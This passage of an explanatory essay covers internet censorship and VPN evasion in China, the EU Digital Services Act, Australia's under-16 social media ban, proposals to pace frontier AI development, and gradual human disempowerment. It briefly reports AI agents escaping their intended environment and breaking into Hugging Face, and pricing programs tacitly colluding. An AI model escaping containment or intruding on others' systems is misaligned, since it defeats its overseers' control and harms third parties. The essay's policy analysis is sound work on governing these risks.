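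The small quiz payments are unlikely to have overcome serious political fear, so Chen and Yang think the students had underestimated what foreign news was worth to them. Fear may matter more today, because Chinese courts have since jailed people for selling unauthorized VPNs. Elite students are also unlike most Chinese internet users. At the higher-ranked university, 22% of students already had a way around the firewall, compared with about 3% at the other.

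### The Instagram block

When censorship relies on people not bothering to get around it, suddenly blocking a service they already use can give them a reason to do so. On 29 September 2014, three days after sit-in protests began in Hong Kong, China suddenly blocked Instagram. Hobbs and Roberts (2018), in *How Sudden Censorship Can Increase Access to Information*, counted the users who attached a location in mainland China to their posts. Anyone who did this after the block had to be using a VPN or something similar. In their sample, the daily number fell from 6,368 to 3,376, so 53% of users had found a way to keep using Instagram.

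VPN Express was the 1,229th most downloaded iPhone app in China on the day before the country blocked Instagram, and the sixth most downloaded the next day. Hobbs and Roberts estimate that between 8 and 16 million people got round the firewall to keep using Instagram. The estimate is rough because it depends on guesses about how many users post and how many of those reveal their location.

When China blocked Instagram in September 2014, during protests in Hong Kong, people who used a VPN to get back onto it could also reach other blocked sites. New Twitter sign-ups from China, where the government had blocked the site since 2009, rose by more than 600% that day. Most of the accounts the new users followed at first belonged to entertainers or athletes, but by their second day they were mentioning Hong Kong politics about as often as established users. Views of blocked pages on Chinese-language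 Wikipedia also rose sharply, including pages about the killings around Tiananmen Square in 1989. The protests themselves do not explain the increase in Twitter sign-ups, because they had begun three days earlier and Twitter use did not jump in Hong Kong.

Some of the effect lasted. Among the Twitter users who discussed the dissident Liu Xiaobo's death in July 2017, about three times as many had joined in the week of the block as in a typical week before it. But about six times as many people as usual had joined that week, so they were on average less likely than other new users to become interested in politics.

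Hobbs and Roberts expect this kind of backfire when a block is sudden, people have no good substitute and the state seldom punishes evasion. China had instead slowed Google's services for years before blocking them completely in 2014, which gave users time to move to Chinese alternatives. After the Instagram block, the government made VPNs less reliable, but nobody outside the government knows whether it did so because of the new VPN users.

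### What porous control achieved

Some Chinese citizens still read banned material, but the country's leaders mostly needed to keep it from the majority and to stop strangers from organizing, and their incomplete controls did both fairly well for years. Chen and Yang note that the government could disrupt VPNs much more thoroughly but usually doesn't, probably because many businesses depend on them. Chinese companies also offered lively social networks as an alternative to foreign sites, whereas Soviet jamming had left people with mainly dull official programmes.

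The controls work worst in a crisis, when people want information badly enough to look for it. In November 2022, after a deadly fire in a locked-down city, crowds in Beijing, Shanghai and elsewhere protested against COVID restrictions, many holding up blank sheets of paper. Videos spread faster than censors could delete them, and some protesters used VPNs to send footage to accounts abroad. The government dropped most of the restrictions in December. It also had the police track down protesters, using intimidation after censorship had failed to stop the videos from spreading.

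### The Digital Services Act

Democratic governments have narrower aims and answer to courts. The European Union's Digital Services Act, which has applied in full since February 2024, requires platforms to let users report illegal content and appeal the removal of their posts, but it does not require anyone to get permission before publishing. Platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must also assess each year the risks they create, take steps to reduce them, and offer a feed not based on profiling the user. Before the Act, platform owners set most such rules themselves.

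The European Commission, the EU's executive, can fine a company up to 6% of its worldwide turnover. In December 2025 it fined X €120 million, partly because the badges Musk had put on sale misled users about who was behind an account.

In 2026 the European Commission turned to platform design. MediaPost's *EU Commission* (2026) reported in July that the Commission objected to infinite scrolling, autoplay, notifications and personalized recommendations on Facebook and Instagram. In November the Commission told TikTok to change its main feed because of a "rabbit hole effect", according to Euronews' *EU tells TikTok to change 'harmful' feed over 'rabbit hole effect'* (2026).

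On 3 December 2026 the European Commission accused Meta of failing to protect users from fraudulent advertisements. *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026) says that millions of these advertisements had been shown billions of times in the EU. Many used faked images of public figures who had supposedly grown rich from an investment. Meta had filed four annual risk reports, but the risk "remained largely unchanged" from one to the next. The finding is preliminary and Meta can contest it, but if it is right, Meta produced the documents the law requires for four years without making its users noticeably safer. The Commission had opened the case in April 2024, more than two and a half years earlier.

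Other parts of the act have changed what companies do. Meta has promised to make it easier to report illegal content and appeal against removals, according to the European Commission's *Commission accepts Meta’s commitments under the DSA to simplify reporting illegal content*. It is much harder to establish whether Europeans now see less illegal or harmful material, because the act applied to the whole EU at once and researchers have no similar group of Europeans not covered by it for comparison.

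### Australia's age limit

Australia's law is easier to evaluate because its immediate aim is simple. Since 10 December 2025, large platforms, including TikTok, Instagram, YouTube and Snapchat, have had to take reasonable steps to stop children under 16 from holding accounts. A platform that systematically fails to do so can be fined up to A$49.5 million, but children and parents face no penalty.

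In January 2026 the government announced that companies had removed or restricted about 4.7 million accounts. That is more than two for every Australian aged 10 to 15, so many must have been spare or unused. The number shows that companies acted, but it is weak evidence of how many children stopped using social media.

Australia's online safety regulator, eSafety, has been tracking children's own behaviour and published its first figures in July. Xinhua's *Social media use among Australian under-16s falling since ban implemented* (2026) reports that the share of under-16s with an account fell from 52.4% in December to 42.1% in March. The share who used social media at all, with or without an account, fell less, from 85.9% to 81.5%. Most of the children who had accounts before the ban had kept them or opened new ones, which eSafety blamed on weak age checks. The ban may not have caused the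 whole change, because the summer holidays begin in December and children may use social media differently in term time.

An independent study led by the University of Newcastle in Australia found even less effect. Researchers questioned 408 people aged 12 to 17 before the ban and again three months after it began. Xinhua's *Australia's social media ban for under-16s shows limited early impact* (2026) reports that more than 85% of those under 16 were still using restricted platforms. About two-thirds of participants had come across an age check, but they often only had to state their age or provide a photo. Between 15 and 19% had used a fake account, and between 9 and 29% had used someone else's.

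Daily use stayed the same among 12- and 13-year-olds and fell slightly among those aged 14 and 15. It rose among older teenagers, whom the ban does not cover. If use would also have risen in the younger groups without the ban, the ban had a slightly larger effect than the changes in those groups show. But the study is small, and 13- and 17-year-olds differ in many other ways.

There is little sign so far that children have moved to something worse since Australia's ban. Holt (2026) reports in *Australia's social media ban for under-16s has had limited impact so far* that eSafety found no statistically significant change in children's use of AI chatbots.

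The government has defended the law by comparing it to the minimum drinking age, according to iTnews' *Gov defends social media ban after study shows most teens still online* (2026). The comparison is fair in one respect, since underage drinking doesn't make that law useless. But a website can't look at its customers as a shopkeeper can, so it has to demand proof of age from adults too or accept many mistakes. By March eSafety was investigating Facebook, Instagram, Snapchat, TikTok and YouTube, and in June the government announced plans to double the maximum fine.

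Tougher enforcement could have a larger effect than these first results suggest. Many children use social media because their friends do, so a child who quits is left out while four in five are still using it. Just as Schelling's households moved because others had, the remaining children would have less reason to stay if better age checks removed enough of the others, though nobody knows how many that would take.

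## Whether the development of advanced AI can be steered

AI developers say it would be easier to slow down if their competitors did too, much as an Australian teenager would find it easier to give up Instagram if her friends did. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reported in July that industry leaders increasingly thought progress might soon have to slow, but that no lab could risk slowing down alone. These leaders are describing a race like the one in the payoff table.

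### The levers and what weakens them

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google make the most capable public models, so a government that wants to influence them has only a few companies to deal with. In June 2026, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from its two newest models, according to the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank. Fortune (2026) reports that both models went offline for several weeks, and that OpenAI had to delay the full release of GPT-5.6 after officials found it had similar abilities. Officials can clearly block or delay a finished model, but it is less clear that they have slowed work on the next one.

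The best *open-weight* models, which anyone can download and run, come from Chinese companies and trail the leaders by some months. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026), by the researcher Sebastian Raschka, cites an index on which the strongest of them in early December was Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, released for download on 4 November. Nobody can recall a model once people have copied it. If only the three leaders slowed down, other developers could catch up within months, though perhaps less quickly because some of them train their models on the answers of better ones, a method called *distillation*.

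The supply of chips is even more concentrated. Nvidia designs most of the chips that train leading models, the Taiwanese company TSMC makes them, and a single Dutch company, ASML, builds the machines that print their finest details. The United States has restricted sales of advanced chips to China since October 2022. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in 2025 that there was no evidence of chips being diverted. At a Senate hearing on 3 December 2026, he testified that he now believes people are smuggling computers containing the chips, according to PBS News. He also said that Nvidia had complied with the controls. It is unclear from his testimony how many chips get through. Smugglers can hide a few servers much more easily than they can fill a data centre with a hundred thousand chips, so the controls may still limit the largest training runs.

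American law on advanced AI mostly requires disclosure. California and New York make developers of the most advanced models publish their safety frameworks and summaries of their tests, according to Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*. Congress has passed nothing comparable. In June the Institute for Security and Technology (2026) described a bipartisan draft, the Great American AI Act, and a developer's proposal to write the state laws into federal law and then stop states from adding their own. Democrats take control of both houses in January, but Steven Cohen, a professor of public affairs at Columbia University, expects the Trump administration to veto whatever they pass (Stanton, 2026, *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*).

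All these levers take time, and AI is now shortening the time available. METR, an independent organization that evaluates AI systems, examined Anthropic's internal data and reported in November 2026 that the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. It thought most of the acceleration came from AI helping with the research. The European Commission needed more than two and a half years to reach a preliminary finding against Meta over fraudulent advertisements. At the pace METR estimated, Anthropic's models would improve as much in that time as they used to in five years. METR's estimate covers one company and one kind of task, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying the information could help other developers speed up.

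### The letter and Amodei's plan

On 28 July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published a letter called "Pacing the Frontier". It had 1,134 signatures that day, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*, and later more than 1,300. Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about AI, lists Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, among the signers. The letter says that competition discourages any company or country from slowing down on its own. It asks the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for controlling the pace of automated AI development. It does not ask anyone to slow down now, as Mowshowitz points out in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*.

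This left open what the tools would be. Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, complains that "no one knows what that means" and expects policymakers to turn to a flawed version unless someone works out a better one first.

In September, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) called for slower capability gains so that safety work could keep up. Its sequel, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), sets out five principles for legislation. Companies would have to assess the risks of each new frontier model and submit it to outside testing, and the government could block training or release. Evaluators would work inside the companies with roughly an employee's access. Legislation would also set a speed limit to prevent *recursive self-improvement*, in which AI builds better AI without human involvement, and a second limit on how fast capabilities advance across the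 industry.

The speed limit is the most concrete part. A company that had trained a much stronger model would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to help build the next one. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, tested this rule in a forecasting model made by the AI Futures Project, a research group. In that forecast, a 60-day wait delayed superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, by about four months. The delay is short because researchers keep using the previous AI model during each wait, and it is only slightly worse. In September Amodei had hoped that pacing might gain an extra year or two. The forecast depends on many guesses about how AI research speeds up, but the reason it gives a short delay does not depend on the exact numbers.

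Amodei rejects a complete pause as infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might build advanced AI first. He would combine domestic rules with tighter export controls to preserve the American lead while companies slow down. Eli Lifland (2026) argues in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* that making superintelligence safe will take many years of slowdown, far longer than the American lead over China. He thinks the United States should pause AI research as soon as possible to show China that it is serious, try very hard to negotiate a deal, and resume as slowly as it can if the talks fail. Amodei and Lifland disagree mainly about how long safety research will take. If a year or two is enough, the United States might be able to slow down without China's agreement.

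David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the November plan "regulatory capture", meaning that a company is shaping regulation for its own benefit, according to Axios' *AI leaders beg* (2026). Anthropic does have a great deal at stake. Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced* notes that the company issued an earlier warning days after filing to sell shares to the public, and that a recent funding round had valued it at close to $1 trillion. Companies have used safety to protect their income before, as the Stationers did when they exploited fear of Catholic pamphlets. But a waiting period applies to companies with new frontier models, so much of the burden would fall on Anthropic. Licensed testing is a likelier route to capture, because a large company can absorb the expense more easily than a newcomer. A rule can also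 work even when it helps its sponsor, as the ozone treaty did although DuPont stood to sell replacements for CFCs.

### OpenAI's proposed yardstick

On 30 November, OpenAI leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman argued in the company's *People must remain in control of the future* for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. The limits could rise as safeguards improved. Developers would therefore need a shared way to measure capability.

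A week earlier, Pachocki (2026) had suggested in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that developers agree not to go below a certain *perplexity* until they could understand and monitor AI to an agreed standard. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better. If a text has N words and the model gave the actual word at position i a probability of p_i, the model's *loss* is L = −(1/N) Σ log p_i, and its perplexity is e^L. A model that always gives the correct word a probability of ¼ has a perplexity of 4, and one that always gives it ½ has a perplexity of 2.

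Anthropic's chief science officer replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), which welcomed the idea of shared measures but found three drawbacks in using loss as a limit. One is that loss measures only *pretraining*, in which a model learns to predict text, and leaves out *reinforcement learning*, the later stage in which the model practises tasks such as writing code and is rewarded for doing well. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, which had roughly the same loss but scored 127 and 149 on a general measure of capability. Another OpenAI model, GPT-4.5, had a lower loss than o3 but scored only 137, according to *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网. A limit on loss would therefore have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3.

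Kaplan also objected that a company could easily make its loss look worse, another case of Goodhart's law. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, give an extreme example. A model that never uses the letter Z assigns zero probability to any word containing it, so its perplexity is infinite, yet it could still be extremely capable. An auditor would notice that trick, but perhaps not a subtler one. Finally, Kaplan worried that a cap would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which he thinks is more likely to produce models that behave in unintended ways.

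These objections reduce the value of a cap without making it useless. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Vladimir Ivanov estimates that open-weight models with the same perplexity gained capability about half as fast as the best open-weight models did. If the same held for the leading companies, which Ivanov says is far from certain, a cap would at most halve the speed of progress. Larsen and colleagues support the cap as a start but warn that companies could keep discovering better training methods while it was in force. If regulators lifted it after two years, or one company broke it then, two years of discoveries could go into a model at once.

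Pachocki admitted that publishing OpenAI's loss figures would give competitors a clearer view of its position. Less than two weeks later, Kaplan published Anthropic's figures. Rivals can evidently match one another's openness as well as speed, at least when openness does them little harm.

### A compact and a lawsuit

On 30 November, the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, proposed a "Manchester Compact" between governments, covering human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. Britain will use its 2027 presidency of the G20 to seek the agreement. The G20 is a group of large economies that includes the United States and China, the two countries whose agreement matters most. Governments would agree to principles more readily than to limits, but principles would change less. To restrain a government that saw an advantage in pressing on with AI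 development, a compact would need something like the Montreal Protocol's trade penalties and payments.

Public Citizen and other non-profit groups sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco on 12 November, asking a judge to block further development of the most advanced models. According to Claims Journal, the groups rely on California's laws against unfair business practices and on company leaders' own warnings that AI could threaten humanity.

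A court order would bind all five companies at once, so none would have to hold back alone, but it would not cover Moonshot or other foreign developers outside the court's jurisdiction. The suit could also have an unwelcome side effect, as the Prodigy ruling did. If judges treat executives' warnings as evidence against their companies, executives will have a reason to stop giving them.

### Anthropic's promise to pause

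In September 2023 Anthropic published a safety policy under which it would pause training if its models became more dangerous than its safeguards could handle. In February 2026 it dropped its unilateral commitments to pause. Kaplan told *Time* magazine that stopping would not help anyone if competitors were racing ahead. Anthropic argued in the new policy that if careful developers paused, those with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful ones would no longer be able to do useful safety research. The company also said that tests often could not settle whether a model had crossed a danger threshold, and that no company could reach the highest levels of security without government help. It replaced the old promise with regular risk reports, public safety goals and a separate list of what it thought the whole industry should do.

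On 18 November the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, organized a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company". The signers included the computer scientist Judea Pearl and the psychologist Steven Pinker. They accused Anthropic of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first, and the organizers cited the February decision.

Anthropic's reasoning is sound within its limits, and the payoff table supports it, but the same reasoning applied in 2023. A promise to pause matters only when a company has a strong reason not to pause, and the most likely reason was always that competitors would carry on. If the promise was never meant to hold in that situation, it gave the public much less protection than it seemed to.

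The substitute has problems too. METR concluded in November that Anthropic's August risk report had understated how much the company's progress was accelerating. METR could find this out only because Anthropic let it see internal data, which many companies would not have done.

Anthropic has since restrained itself in smaller ways. Stanton reports that it postponed training its next model from November to January to improve security and the model's behaviour. Stanton also reports that the company will wait 14 days after training each new frontier model before using it in research on improving later ones. Gould and Bostock estimate that this wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days if the whole industry followed it. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, calls the offer hopelessly inadequate. If superintelligence is six model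 generations away, as he supposes, the waits would delay it by only 84 days even if all research stopped during each one.

OpenAI has also held back voluntarily. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reports that in August, OpenAI's AI agents escaped their intended environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and that OpenAI paused parts of its frontier development.

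Amodei thinks competition can spread such practices. He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices attracted them, and says those companies almost always become more interested in the practice. This "race to the top" is a real mechanism, though Amodei has a stake in how well it appears to work. It should work best for practices that burden a company less than losing good staff would, such as publishing a report or admitting an evaluator. An open-ended pause is a far greater burden, and Anthropic gave up its own promise of one before it ever had to keep it. Amodei also writes that nobody should trust self-regulation as a complete solution, because one company's defection is enough to endanger the public.

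### The request to pause code-breaking research

Encryption protects bank transfers, private messages and government secrets, and much of it relies on mathematical problems that nobody can solve quickly. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that in the summer of 2026 Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told the US government they were making unexpectedly fast progress on mathematics that might help to break encryption. The companies had not broken it but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power. The government asked them to pause. Officials feared, among other things, that China might steal the work.

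Faisal (2026), in *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports*, relays a *New York Times* account that the request came from the National Security Agency (NSA), which both protects American communications and breaks foreign codes. The agency reportedly wanted any further research confined to a small team working closely with it. On 8 December, Barrett (2026) reported in *NSA says it isn't slowing AI* that the agency disputed these accounts.

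In a joint statement on 5 December, OpenAI and Anthropic said their researchers had independently found weaknesses in some of the encryption that protects the internet. The weaknesses posed no immediate threat and did not affect newer standards designed to withstand quantum computers. The companies had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping people develop new attacks. They did not announce a pause, and VandeHei says it is unclear whether all the laboratories agreed to one.

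The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser supports careful disclosure but opposes slowing the research, because nobody can assume that discoveries will stay inside one country or a few laboratories (*In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography, not less*, 2026). The joint statement supports her view, because if two companies found weaknesses independently, a third group could too. A pause would then leave defenders knowing less than an attacker who had carried on.

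The request is still easier to defend than the 1990s export controls on encryption programs, which anyone could copy. Here the government wants to delay an attack that may need enormous computing power while banks and websites move to the newer standards. The delay can be worthwhile even if others eventually find the same weaknesses, provided organizations switch before rivals find them. In early December, the NSA urged organizations to switch. Stopping research into better defences would be much harder to justify.

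The request is hard to judge as an example of steering because secrecy prevents outsiders from knowing whether it reduced the laboratories' research. VandeHei adds that the NSA examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knew and sometimes slows them, and that the government has rejected or pulled back several. VandeHei considers the handling of the encryption problem smart and proactive. It may have been, but companies and citizens cannot challenge decisions they don't know about. Amodei's plan would also let the government block models, but under a defined procedure meant to prevent "arbitrary, secretive judgement calls".

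### How far earlier cases apply

Some parts of AI development are much easier to copy than others, so no single past technology is a good guide to all of it.

| What a governor might restrict | Who can do it | Ease of checking | Closest earlier case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training the most capable models | A few companies with huge data centres | Good for the buildings, poor for the work inside | Nuclear weapons |
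| Running a published open-weight model | Anyone with suitable computers | Very poor | Encryption software |
| Discovering better training methods | Skilled researchers, increasingly with AI | Very poor | Textile machinery |

Large data centres use a great deal of power and are about as hard to hide as uranium enrichment plants. An inspector who finds enriched uranium knows roughly what it is for, but the same chips can train a new model or answer customers' questions, so inspectors would need to see what the computers were doing. They would also have to keep up with new training methods, which may let a smaller data centre do the work of a large one. A researcher who changes jobs can take such a method along from memory, as Samuel Slater did with the designs of spinning machines.

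States that gave up nuclear weapons could often rely on an ally's protection, and DuPont had other gases to sell. A country that gives up advanced AI has no comparable substitute because, as the Mechanize essay argues, AI offers an advantage in almost every kind of work. No earlier technology in the comparison, such as the spinning machine, helped as directly to develop its own successor. If AI increasingly does this, a short lead could grow into a long one, and each laboratory has more reason to fear falling behind.

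A state that would probably lose control of the AI it built would do better to stop, even without a treaty or a penalty, although the payoff table gives the best result to a state that presses on alone. Amodei thinks that developers can make the risk very small with the right choices, while Lifland thinks nobody is close to knowing how. Governments that came to share Lifland's view would have a much stronger reason to hold back and a better chance of convincing one another that they would. China and the United States have taken a small step in that direction with a hotline for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei mentions with approval. A shared record of accidents could change each government's expectations more than further predictions from the companies would.

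## Whether people would still steer a society run largely by AI systems

Most proposals to slow AI development aim to stop companies from losing control of a powerful model. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that people could also lose control of their societies slowly, even if every model did what its users asked. They use the title phrase to mean the loss of human influence over the economy, culture and the state as AI systems take over the work that kept these responsive to people.

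### Why institutions have served people

Kulveit and colleagues start from the claim that economies, states and cultures have served people fairly well, though far from perfectly. People influence these systems on purpose when they vote, strike or boycott a company. They may have a more important but less visible influence because none of these systems can run without people.

Consumer spending makes up about 70% of US output, so companies mostly make what households want, and households can pay because companies need their work. States need taxpayers, soldiers and officials, and most laws work only because most people obey them willingly. Even a dictator needs police who will carry out orders. A cultural practice that ruins a community tends to disappear with it, which limits how harmful such practices can become.

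AI could replace people in all these roles. A company whose rivals use AI to work better and more cheaply has to do the same or lose customers, and governments similarly fear falling behind other governments. As AI replaces people, they lose bargaining power, and those who run companies and states lose a practical reason to look after them.

States can regulate markets, and voters can replace governments, so one system might correct another. But Kulveit and colleagues point out that influence between systems can also do harm. The tobacco industry spent decades using its money to shape laws and public attitudes. A company that profits from replacing workers could likewise lobby against limits on doing so, and each win would give it more money for lobbying.

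In the milder outcome, people live comfortably on benefits or dividends but have less and less say in what the economy produces. In the worse one, AI-run businesses outbid them for land and energy until they can't afford necessities.

### A state that no longer lives on wages

Income and payroll taxes supply more than four-fifths of US federal revenue, and most of that comes from wages. Suppose a government taxes all income at 30%, and spending 1 unit on schools raises future wages by 4 units. The government collects 4 × 0.3 = 1.2 units in extra tax, which is more than it spent. Now suppose AI takes over much of the skilled work, so the same spending raises wages by only 1 unit and brings in 0.3 units of tax. Spending 1 unit on power lines for data centres, by contrast, raises AI companies' profits by 5 units and brings in 1.5 units of tax.

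A finance minister who only wants to balance the budget now has a reason to cut schools and build power lines. Voters can still insist on schools, but each unit spent on them now costs the budget 0.7 units, whereas it used to produce a surplus of 0.2.

The government could tax AI profits and pay everyone an income. Kulveit and colleagues include such taxes among their remedies, but warn that citizens would depend on a state that no longer depended on them. A general strike would cost the treasury little. If machines also did the work of soldiers and police, there would be no soldiers or officers who could side with protesters by refusing orders.

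*Rentier states* are countries that live mainly on income such as oil revenue. Many political scientists think such income makes rulers less answerable to citizens. The evidence is mixed. Saudi Arabia fits the theory, but Norway was a democracy before it found oil in 1969 and has remained one.

Alaskans could still punish a governor after the state stopped taxing their income. Alaska abolished its personal income tax in 1980, and in some later years oil supplied about 90% of its general revenue. The state pays residents a yearly dividend from an oil fund. In 2016 Governor Bill Walker cut the dividend by about half, to $1,022, to help close a deficit. He became unpopular and dropped out of the 2018 election, which Mike Dunleavy won after promising full dividends.

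Norway and Alaska suggest that established democratic institutions can survive a change in where government revenue comes from. But both governments still needed people as workers, officials and police, so these cases don't show whether such institutions would survive if AI reduced that need too.

### Why obedient AI would not be enough

Each step benefits some person or organization, so none of this requires an AI system that seeks power. A company saves on wages, an army risks fewer soldiers, and a lonely person gets a companion. Like Schelling's households, they respond to their own situations without choosing the overall result.

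AI researchers try to *align* systems, which usually means making them do what their users or designers intend. Suppose a landowner, a bank and a city council each have a perfectly aligned AI system. The landowner's system finds the highest bidder, the bank's finds the safest borrowers, and the council's finds the cheapest way to answer complaints. If AI companies pay the most and repay most reliably, land and credit go to businesses that employ hardly anyone, and residents who complain get automated replies, even though every system has done what its user intended.

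A well-aligned assistant might also warn its user where this was leading and help people bargain together. Kulveit and colleagues themselves recommend developing AI delegates that could argue for people's interests. This weakens the pessimistic case, but a warning doesn't remove the competitive pressure. A company that keeps its staff after its rivals have replaced theirs still loses customers, however well it understands the problem. Delegates would help most if they could negotiate agreements that bound the rivals too. Rich users might also afford better delegates than poor users can.

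### What the argument leaves out

In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) objects that such scenarios include only feedback that makes matters worse. People notice what is happening to them, argue about what it means and organize. His examples are the Luddites, who broke textile machines in 1811 and 1812, and the English farm workers who broke threshing machines in the Swing Riots of the early 1830s. In 2023, the Writers Guild of America went on strike, partly to demand rules on AI.

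Jedlička grants that the machine-breakers often had little lasting effect. He may concede too much, because the historians Eric Hobsbawm and George Rudé judged the Swing Riots the most effective of these movements, with threshing machines slow to return. The striking writers won limits on how studios could use AI by withholding work the studios needed, but the same strike would fail against a studio that no longer needed writers. Resistance is therefore a good objection if people organize early and turn their leverage into lasting rules, but a weaker one if they wait until AI has replaced them.

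Jedlička also doubts that every country would follow the same path. The European Union protects workers more than the United States does, and China's government controls companies more tightly. Past decisions can also lock countries into different systems. Kulveit and colleagues do discuss regulation and taxes on AI revenue, so it goes too far to say they ignore all countervailing feedback. But they expect limits on AI to be mostly stopgaps, because countries that adopted them could fall behind the others. Jedlička's alternative isn't necessarily better, since he thinks people who depend on AI companies could come into open conflict with those who have lost their jobs.

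Voters might keep their power without working. Retired people do little paid work, yet politicians avoid cutting their pensions because so many of them vote. This is a strong counterexample to the idea that political power depends on work, though pensioners also have allies among workers who expect to retire themselves.

Ordinary people might also keep control if they owned enough shares in AI companies. Kulveit and colleagues cite an argument by Beren Millidge that ownership may not be enough. English landowners were rich and powerful when the Industrial Revolution began, but they lost influence to entrepreneurs whose wealth grew faster.

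*Preconditions of gradual disempowerment*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, questions whether society was organized around human flourishing even before AI. Kulveit and colleagues claim only that institutions serve people to some degree, which is enough for their argument because even a system that serves people badly could get worse.

Others point to how slowly AI has changed society so far. The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026) reports a lecture by Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures. He said that if people who expect machines to take over had heard about today's AI five or ten years ago, they would have predicted much more joblessness by now. He acknowledged he could be wrong, particularly if autonomous AI companies begin to beat human competitors.

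### Evidence that could settle it

High employment today fits both views. In a simplified model that Kulveit and colleagues present, wages first rise, because people become more productive at the tasks AI can't yet do, then collapse before automation is complete.

Labour's share of income doesn't settle the question either. Employees' pay and benefits made up slightly less than half of US gross domestic income in the third quarter of 2026. This share was about 58% in 1970 and had fallen by several points long before language models existed. Economists have blamed foreign competition, weaker unions and the growing power of large companies, among other causes. This measure isn't comparable with the roughly 60% that Kulveit and colleagues cite, which includes an estimate for self-employed people's work.

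Labor's share of income doesn't measure people's influence. Employees could earn good wages for carrying out AI systems' decisions. People could also live mostly on dividends and still control companies as shareholders and governments as voters. A falling labor share would be more worrying if the lost income went to a few owners and if governments also became less responsive to everyone else.

Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking how many major corporate decisions AI systems make, how much money they spend without supervision, and how complex laws become. Researchers could also study the first places where government revenue stops depending on wages. Loudoun County in Virginia gets a large share of its tax revenue from data centres, which gives its leaders a strong reason to approve more. In March 2025, after residents complained, the county ended automatic approval of new data centres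 in many areas. One county proves little, but if many such governments kept responding to residents, the argument that governments listen to people less when they depend less on taxing their wages would look weaker.

Comparing countries would test the larger disagreement. If a big economy kept limits on replacing people with AI for decades without falling far behind, Jedlička's expectation of lasting differences would gain support. If countries repealed such limits one after another and cited foreign competition, Kulveit and colleagues would look right. Governments may not be able to wait for the answer, since by then they could have lost the means to change course.

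### Better tools for those who govern

AI could also make societies easier to steer. Fernando Paolo and colleagues used it to analyse satellite images from 2017 to 2021, and reported in 2024 that about three-quarters of the world's industrial fishing vessels did not appear in public tracking systems. A government can't protect a fishery from boats it doesn't know about. Sensors and AI can also detect some things that skilled workers once judged by feel, such as when a machine is about to fail. A ministry might test a policy in thousands of simulations before adopting it, then adjust it within days if the results differed from the forecast.

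Citizens could also use AI to steer society. In a 2024 study at Google DeepMind, Michael Henry Tessler and colleagues had a language model draft statements that groups of people with opposing political views could accept. Participants preferred its drafts to those of human mediators 56% of the time, and the groups became less divided. A model can also summarize 10,000 responses to a public consultation in minutes, though somebody still has to check that the summary is fair.

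The people and companies that governments regulate would have better tools too. Suppose AI multiplied a regulator's possible responses by 8 but the possible disturbances by 32. By Ashby's law, the minimum number of outcomes would then rise fourfold, and the regulator would have less control than before. For example, a tax office might detect ten times as many evasion schemes while companies invented twenty times as many.

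Better steering by governments also doesn't necessarily give people more control. A state with excellent surveillance and obedient machines might hit its targets more often than any state in history while its citizens had no say in them. TechRadar's *We will learn quickly and course correct* quotes Sam Altman's view that a handful of companies could hold future power by controlling superintelligence, or people could hold it "in a decentralized way". SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman voices fears that control of AI could be centered* (2026) reports that he again warned of control by a few companies or people in August 2026. OpenAI, which he runs, is one of the companies most likely to gain that control. Open models and public data such as the fishing maps would spread the capacity to steer more widely, though open models would also spread the capacity to do harm.

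### When AI agents deal with one another

AI agents increasingly trade, negotiate and share work, and simple pricing programs have already learned to keep prices high without being told to. Ariel Flint Ashery, Luca Maria Aiello and Andrea Baronchelli (2025) studied language models in groups of 24 or more. Pairs of models repeatedly chose a name from a list and scored points if they matched. Each model remembered only its recent rounds and had no information about the rest of the group, yet the groups each settled on a single name. Some names won far more often than others, even when a model tested alone showed no preference between them, so testing each model separately would have missed this bias.

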